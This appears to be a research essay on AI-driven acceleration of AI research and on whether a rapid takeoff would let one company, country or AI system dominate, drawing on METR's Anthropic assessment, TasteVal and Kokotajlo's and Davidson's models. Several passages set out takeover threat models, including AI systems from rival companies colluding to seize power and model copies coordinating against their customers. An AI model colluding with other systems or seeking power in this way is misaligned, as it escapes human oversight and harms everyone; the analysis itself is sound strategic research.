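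To estimate r, researchers compare how fast some kind of software has improved with how fast the effort going into it has grown. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI did this for several fields. Its central estimates were about 0.8 for a leading chess program, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, all very uncertain. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth weighed such evidence and concluded that r could well be above 1 for AI software. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of about 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top the whole process is over within eight months, so the published estimates don't settle whether AI research can accelerate itself.

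### What the model leaves out

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the model omits this need. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, in the sense that doubling the labour alone raises research output by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2. For the company with r = 1.5, each doubling would take 12 percent longer than the last. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software also makes many experiments cheaper, and a better researcher learns more from each one.

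Some tasks may also resist automation. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. Efficiency must have an upper limit too, since a given chip can do only so many calculations, but nobody knows how many doublings remain.

However, the supply of chips isn't fixed. Companies keep buying more, which can sustain AI progress when gains from software alone would slow.

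### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was accelerating AI research inside a leading company. Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, investigate from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees for eleven weeks, from mid-August to the end of October. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

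METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks reflects ability in the wider world.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

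The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with progress otherwise following the old trend. The case for a lasting change in speed depends on models that Anthropic has kept for its own use.

A faster rate doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change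 soon.

Most of the reasoning behind these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which are needed to work out r. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The claim that its models are improving twice as fast might well appeal to investors, but METR had no interest in attracting them, and Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious than METR's.

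In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of research that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

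### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from METR's estimate. AI improves through better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the labour speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that labour must speed up 10 times.

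In informal reports, Anthropic's staff have put their own speedup at about 12 times, which fits. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers take about 20 percent longer over their tasks, even though the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then. METR tried to repeat the trial, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that the new data were unreliable. Their refusal is some evidence that the tools now help, although it can't show by how much.

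Cotra's arithmetic also implies that each doubling of the pace of AI progress requires a much larger labour speedup than the last. If training compute and software contributed equally to progress before AI began to help, software had to go three times as fast to double the total pace, and would have to go seven times as fast to double it again. Squaring those numbers gives a labour speedup of 9 for the first doubling and 49 for the second, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra thinks AI may well supply this, because better models will speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation requires the labour speedup to grow very quickly, not just to continue.

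The companies' own figures are generally smaller the more directly they measure progress. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about monthly. The research organization also runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI (2026) observes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, cites a more telling comparison, in which OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

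Anthropic's best-known figure has the same problem. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to it and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Estimates for Anthropic's researchers alone range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 12.

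A better measure would be the share of research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track this, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

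### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, much depends on how well they are chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose them, often called research taste, separately from coding skill. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting the data to train a language model, the AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single high-end chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time. The study also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

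The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much to reach the same results. Each attempt cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for a human. Model efficiency doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

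Better taste has the same effect as more chips, which weakens the objection that experiments will hold the loop back. In 2026, economists led by Tom Cunningham estimated that research effort must increase by 0.154 with each point on the Epoch index for the loop to sustain itself, but the observed effect was only about 0.09. Their estimate left out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that adding it makes the loop self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. Even a few remaining human jobs could mean faster progress rather than an explosion. If people still receive a third of the money, the loop can sustain itself only when the true value lies in the top half of that range, and it fails altogether once experiments account for more than about 30 percent of the budget.

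The same experiment also gives less support to an explosion than its headline suggests. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration. Quality relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the results they end up with are improving at the old pace. They also got there without new ideas. Among 540 final submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, not one contained a structural component that was new to the research literature. (The human experts invented nothing either, so perhaps a 40-hour task on one chip leaves little room for it.)

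Real research is also messier than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work to METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on tasks where a computer can check success. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

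This gap plausibly exists because developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program either runs or fails than when a research direction takes a year to evaluate. The gap may close as developers find better ways to train judgment. For now, AI is strongest in the parts of research that give quick feedback.

### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

Naam objects that research has diminishing returns at every step, and that full automation won't remove them. In a September essay, Naam tentatively estimated that the measured software loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a similar point about the rising cost of research. On this view, AI companies may need ever better AI just to maintain the current rate of progress.

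Diminishing returns alone don't decide the question, because r already includes them. In the company with r = 1.5, every doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, and progress still accelerates. The sceptics are right only if returns diminish fast enough to bring r below the threshold. Naam accepts that this is a quantitative question and promises to revise the estimate as new data come in. METR published its assessment a few weeks later. A company that needed better AI just to maintain its pace would not have doubled that pace, so Naam should raise the estimate in response to the assessment, even if the lower figure of 1.4 is right.

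*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) reviews experiments with teams of agents and finds that adding agents helps teams finish many problems sooner but helps much less with solving harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. This matters because many forecasts assume that a company running millions of copies of an AI researcher at once would make great discoveries. TasteVal's two trends fit Naam's distinction fairly well, since speed has improved much faster than the quality of the best result.

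The objection applies only partly to the speedup Cotra describes. In a tenfold speedup, it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which is different from having nine assistants. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. Each new generation of models is also more capable than the last, whereas Naam's evidence is about copies of the same model. But thinking faster may not be enough either if the next breakthroughs require ideas that no current model can produce.

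Physical experiments are another obstacle, because greater intelligence doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for useful hypotheses by testing them one at a time. More intelligent agents pick better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long. The highly intelligent agent finished up to about nine times as fast as an ordinary one. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, but only 9.4 when they were quick, as on a computer.

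The ninefold limit comes from the design of the simulation. The ordinary agent deliberately picks the best hypothesis 10 percent of the time and the highly intelligent agent does so 90 percent of the time, so the advantage can't exceed 9. Luuk's agents also can't invent a faster test, or learn from one test what would otherwise take five. But the basic point still holds, since some processes do take a minimum amount of time.

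Luuk grants that slow physical experiments mostly don't limit purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. A large training run can take months, but researchers can try many ideas on small models first. Slow experiments are therefore a weak reason to doubt that software can improve itself quickly, but a better reason to doubt that centuries of progress in medicine, materials or weapons would follow within weeks. They would also slow the manufacture of new chips, which matters if AI can't keep improving through software alone.

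### The odds of a rapid takeoff

Some forecasters have already shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now think that in 2027 AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers by enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. If the recent trend in TasteVal continues and applies to all of research taste, the chance in their model that improving taste alone would make the loop run away rises from 51 to 88 percent.

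The model also underestimated the pace of change. Even its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. This error is a reason to take rapid change more seriously, but also a reason not to trust the model's new dates very much.

METR's estimate that the pace of progress doubles isn't enough to show that the feedback loop will run away. Suppose that computing power and research effort both double once a year, and that r is 0.7. Software then doubles 0.7 times a year, and adding the growth in computing power gives 1.7 doublings of overall capability. If AI then takes over all the research, research effort grows with both computing power and software. Software eventually settles at about 2.3 doublings a year, and overall capability at 3.3. Progress is then 1.96 times as fast as before, almost exactly METR's estimate, but it stays at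 that pace.

However, humans still do the most important parts of Anthropic's research. If partial automation has already doubled the pace, full automation should increase it further, which suggests that r is higher than 0.7. But handing a task to AI can also give a one-time boost, and Anthropic has handed over a great many tasks in a year. A second assessment in mid-2027 would be more useful than further argument about the first. If the pace has risen to three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, the case for runaway progress will be much stronger.

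For now, any probability is a judgment. A takeoff lasting months requires AI to take over nearly all AI research, the loop to sustain itself after that, and improvement to continue fast enough and long enough to reach superintelligence. If the chances of these are 80, 60 and 70 percent, each assuming the one before, a rapid takeoff is about 34 percent likely. Most of the disagreement is over the second number. Somebody who shares Naam's doubts and puts it at 20 percent gets 11 percent overall, and somebody who accepts the 88 percent figure gets 49 percent. About one in three seems reasonable, though so high a figure would have been hard to justify before METR's assessment and TasteVal.

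That is the chance of a rapid takeoff, whether or not one actor dominates. If one actor dominates in half of all rapid takeoffs, the rapid single-actor scenario has a probability of about 17 percent. In the earlier worked example, that is enough for the scenario to deserve the next unit of work if early work can help, but not if early work is futile in four out of five rapid takeoffs. The "half" is a placeholder, and the right figure depends on how acceleration affects the gap between the leader and its rivals.

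## Whether a lead becomes dominance

A rapid takeoff could leave several companies and countries roughly level, or turn a lead of a few weeks into control of the world. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader gets, how easily rivals can copy it, and whether better AI gives its owner power over everyone else.

### What counts as dominance

In Bostrom's 2014 book, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the actor could do. An actor with this advantage might still be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

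Having a decisive advantage is also different from being a singleton, which already rules the world and may have come to do so by treaty. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It is debatable whether it could have conquered the world, but it didn't become a singleton.

Most leads are much smaller than a decisive advantage, which has to be enough to prevail against all rivals together, including whatever they have kept back for retaliation. A company with the best model can charge more for it, but its customers can switch and its government can still tax it, regulate it or close it down. Similarly, a country with the best air force can win particular wars but can't dictate to a rival with nuclear missiles.

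It is also not obvious what counts as "one actor". A reasonable test is whether a single decision-making process can direct the capability against everybody else. A million copies of one model are a single actor if they share goals and can coordinate, even if they work for different customers in different countries. If each copy faithfully serves its own customer, there are as many actors as customers. The difference may not become visible until the copies' goals conflict with their customers' goals.

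Several companies under one government are also hard to classify as one actor or many. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but in an emergency the US government might direct all three, and China would then face one opponent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's AI was supporting American military operations. Segal considers it an open question whether the firms or the state will govern AI, so the number of actors in the United States is also uncertain.

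Kokotajlo counts a successful coalition as "just another project", which makes a single winner rather easy to find, because any winning side qualifies. It would be better to count a coalition as one actor only while its members have no reason to break away. If 51 of 100 equally powerful people join forces and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

AI systems could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo imagines systems built by competing companies deciding at some point to stop serving people and take power together. The world would look multipolar until then, but people would face a single bloc afterwards.

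### What a three-month lead is worth

When AI progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same length on the calendar and still grow enormously:

gap in months of former progress = rival's delay in months × leader's speed

Speed here is a multiple of the former pace. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later. If the leader has doubled its speed, the rival is behind by six months of former progress. If the leader moves ten times as fast, the gap is worth 30 months. (The leader must have kept up that speed for the whole three months.)

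In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used the same idea to argue that one project could dominate even if takeoff is slow. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that size, so Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

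The history is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a German army sent from 1939 to 1910 would have terrified the world but lost the trade and supply networks it ran on. Kokotajlo describes a leader whose advantage narrows to six months and is still worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. To match the roughly 30 years between 1910 and 1939, progress would have to be 60 times as fast with a six-month lead and 120 times as fast with a three-month lead.

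Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and retracted the central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens when every company keeps all its discoveries secret. If instead 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the second car soon reaches any given point only a fraction of a second after the first. The wind represents ideas that everybody can use.

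Kokotajlo's model is easy to extend with numbers. Suppose two companies start three months apart and are equally good at research, so that what each discovers for itself is proportional to what it already knows. Both then speed up tenfold:

| Share of the leader's progress that is its own and stays secret | Gap in months of former progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position |
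|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 3 months |
| 50% | 9.5 | 4 weeks |
| 30% | 6 | 18 days |
| 10% | 3.8 | 11 days |
| 0% | 3 | 9 days |

For a share s, the gap grows by a factor of roughly 10^s. So 30 months is the extreme case, and a leader that gets most of its ideas from public research gains very little from a general acceleration. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that does 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The table supports this only modestly. After a tenfold acceleration, such a company would be 18 days ahead and would have to do something drastic in that time.

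### How rivals catch up, and how leaders stop them

Publication may reveal more than the publisher intends. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an early OpenAI model that could reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but its announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. According to the essay, that announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

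When a company sells access to its model, rivals can collect the model's answers and train their own systems on them, a practice called distillation. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's members have political reasons to prefer that explanation, but distillation would explain some otherwise puzzling test results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as one reason a leading Chinese model does so much worse at hacking than at other things.

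Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run them. Some rivals steal. Britain tried to stop the export of its early industrial machinery, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. But even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

The simplest defence is to use the best model only in-house. Outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't query, and the owner still benefits from the research it does. But the owner loses the revenue from selling it, and competitors who sell theirs may end up with more money for chips. In 2019, when training a leading model was much cheaper, Kokotajlo thought investors would support a silent project for about five years, pointing out that DeepMind had never made a profit.

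A known leader also attracts talent and money, and it can lobby for rules that keep others out. Most importantly, it can buy chips, which others can't copy from a published paper. Segal reports that, measured by the performance of chip clusters, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power as of May 2025 and China had 15 percent.

Fully automating research might make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human researcher will know anything worth leaking, and no human spy will be able to get a job among them. This is plausible for ideas, but the AI researchers are themselves files, so a thief who copied them would get the whole research staff.

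### Whether several powers can last

Rivals don't have to match the leader to survive. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page, reconstructs Christiano's reply to fears of a single winner: the runners-up will have AI that is almost as capable, and they can use it to fight back. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't need to fight the US government. It could take it over from within through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, all with the help of AI. (Kokotajlo usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company.)

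Others go further than Kokotajlo and argue that a world with several powers can last only if there is never an intelligence explosion. In their view, even if takeoff is gradual at first, small differences in research ability will compound once AIs do most of the research. The fixed-chip model from the discussion of self-improvement shows when this happens. Suppose two companies are three months apart, learn nothing from each other, and each take three months to double their software efficiency the first time. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is about 29 times as efficient as the follower's if r is 1.5, because progress accelerates and the follower has completed only about five doublings. The leader's software is twice as efficient if r is 1, and about 4 percent more efficient if r is 0.7.

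This supports the claim that explosions favour a single winner, but only if the companies really learn nothing from each other. If they copy each other freely, several could go through the explosion together. They, or their AIs, might also agree to stop improving for a while. And a world without an explosion could still end up with one power, through conquest or through slow economic growth. All four combinations of speed and number are therefore possible:

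| | One actor dominates | Several actors remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff of months or less** | A company automates its research, tells nobody, and is years ahead before its rivals notice | Three companies go through an explosion a few weeks apart, hiring one another's staff and copying one another's models |
| **Takeoff of years or longer** | A country keeps its best AI and robots from foreigners for 15 years, until its economy dwarfs all the others | Companies sell AI everywhere, free copies follow within months, and no country gets far ahead |

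### Attack, defence and delay

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, reduce the number of survivors to a race between attack and defence. They assume that the first power-seeking AGI will attack its potential rivals as soon as it can, and that the second will prepare a defence. A single system wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

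Lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's. For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second system can't defend itself in time. In one of the paper's illustrations, someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days might put the probability of a single winner at 92 percent or more.

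In the model, attackers have an advantage even when defence is as quick as attack, because defenders start late. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers also have an advantage when both sides have invested little. If each side finds one weakness in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker gets in. A defender with enough resources to find and repair nearly every weakness does much better.

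The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the condition. Both systems have to go through it, so it adds the same amount to each side and cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time has no causal effect on how many powers survive. That would be a strong reason to treat speed and number as separate questions if speed didn't change the other quantities, but it can. Suppose an attack takes 10 months to prepare, a defence takes 4 and the lag is 3. The defence is ready after 7 months, and both systems survive. If both systems work ten times as fast but the second starts no earlier, the attack takes 1 month and the defence takes 0.4, but the lag is still 3. The defence would then be ready only after 3.4 months, so the first system wins. Rapid progress therefore favours a single winner unless it also shortens the lag.

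Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several powers. If each AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner leaves people with a 10 percent chance of safety, while a large population of AGIs would include some allies. They admit that people might also die in wars between the systems. The argument depends on each system's values being independent of the others', which is doubtful if most of the systems are copies of a few models or were trained similarly.

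### Outgrowing everybody else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could dominate without a military attack, by growing until other economies no longer mattered. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots do all the work, a larger economy can build more of them, and they can build still more. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so the largest economy increases its lead.

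Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so this works only for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

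A bare majority doesn't help much, however. In Davidson's simplified equation, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A bloc that starts with 51 percent of output has to grow almost 200-fold before it reaches 90 percent, while one that starts with 70 percent has to grow only sixfold. In the first case the smaller bloc would have plenty of time to notice what was happening, and in the second it would have much less.

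No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that it might temporarily reduce output in every country to a third of its previous level. An economy that later doubles every few months could soon recover, though a government would have to be willing to risk the initial loss.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could take apart and copy the technologies the leader has to discover. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to, say, German factories, which have the machines and workers that AI lacks, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and impoverish its allies along with its enemies. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a concerted effort, but isn't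 sure that it would. Most likely, a group of allies would extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also do it.

Turning a lead into dominance would be harder for a company. In Davidson's generous example, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and robots that double every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected such equipment to double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He now considers faster doubling more plausible if an explosion in software comes first. At either rate, the company would need the government not to intervene.

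### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American AI companies are close together in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each scored about 156, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. The margins of error overlap heavily. Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the four-point gap between first and fourth equals perhaps three or four months of progress.

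The gap between countries is larger. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14). In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before. If the whole American frontier were doing the same, and China followed the same path 7 months later, that delay would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace.

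A small percentage gap in AI performance can correspond to a long delay. Chinese sources and American headlines sometimes describe the two countries as nearly tied. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were 8 points behind the best closed ones, or about 5 percent of the leading score. Epoch AI counts that gap as four months, but at a rate of 14 points a year it would be nearly seven months.

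The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of web-page coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The hacking gap had not closed by November, when Barry measured another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Hacking ability matters much more than web-page coding for gaining a decisive advantage.

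All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR's evidence that Anthropic has accelerated depends largely on such models, so the leader is probably further ahead than the public scores suggest, and outsiders can't be sure which company it is.

The US government is also trying to widen the gap with China. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres, but since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Ahmed suggests that Chinese models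 may fall as much as nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

A nine-month gap would be only slightly worse than the average since 2023. China also has many companies that could catch up. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong developers there, compared with three American champions. The chip controls matter more if AI takes over the research, because chips then determine how many researchers a country has. With five times as many chips, the United States could run five times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

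### Whether capability becomes power

Some people expect a large enough lead in AI to let one actor dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, automated research makes even a small lead impossible to catch. The leader then uses its AI to develop missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that can disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and neutralizes its opponents with little harm to itself. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the military advantage from superintelligence may be comparable only to that from nuclear weapons. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

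Two Washington think tanks questioned the link between AI and power in 2026. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and would have to be cost-effective to change the balance of power. That requirement makes sense for an economy but is less convincing for a conspiracy or a war. Kokotajlo's hypothetical AGI, which costs $10,000 an hour, might still be worth the price to someone planning a coup.

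Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks the path to victory into several steps. A country has to develop better AI, put it to use, and gain a specific advantage over a competitor from it. It then needs a plan for turning that advantage into a worthwhile result while the competitor tries to prevent it. Any of these steps can fail. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some applications but only helpful, useless or even harmful in others. Countermeasures will limit the decisive cases, as will bottlenecks unrelated to AI, and the lead itself may be too small and brief to matter.

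Lohn is surely right about leads like today's, since a country seven months ahead in chatbots can't ignore a rival's submarines. A lead of several years in every technology might be enough for dominance, but the leader would first have to test and build what its AI had designed. If that takes a year and the rival is three months behind, the rival may have its own defences, or attack, before the leader's weapons are ready. Hacking and political manipulation need no factories, so they are the quicker routes to power, and a company would probably have to rely on them.

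We can now replace the earlier placeholder, which assumed that one actor ends up dominant in half of all rapid takeoffs. Half seems too high for a single company or AI system acting alone, because it would have to keep nearly all its progress secret, avoid its own government and gain power within a few months. One in four is more reasonable. A state is better placed, especially the United States, which has most of the chips and might take control of all the leading companies at once. If states add another quarter, the total is still half, but with somewhat better reasons behind it.

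Slow takeoffs give rivals much more time to copy and respond, but a country or bloc could still outgrow the rest, so suppose that one actor comes to dominate in a fifth of them. With a one-in-three chance of a rapid takeoff, the probabilities are roughly 17 percent for rapid and single-actor, 17 percent for rapid and multi-actor, 13 percent for slow and single-actor, and 53 percent for slow and multi-actor. The two standard scenarios leave out the rapid multi-actor and slow single-actor cases, which together account for almost a third of the total. If planners preparing for a rapid single-actor takeoff have only a rogue company or AI system in mind, the probability of that scenario drops to about 8 percent, just under the 9 percent it would need to receive the next unit of work in the earlier worked example.

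## What could go wrong in a rapid single-actor takeoff

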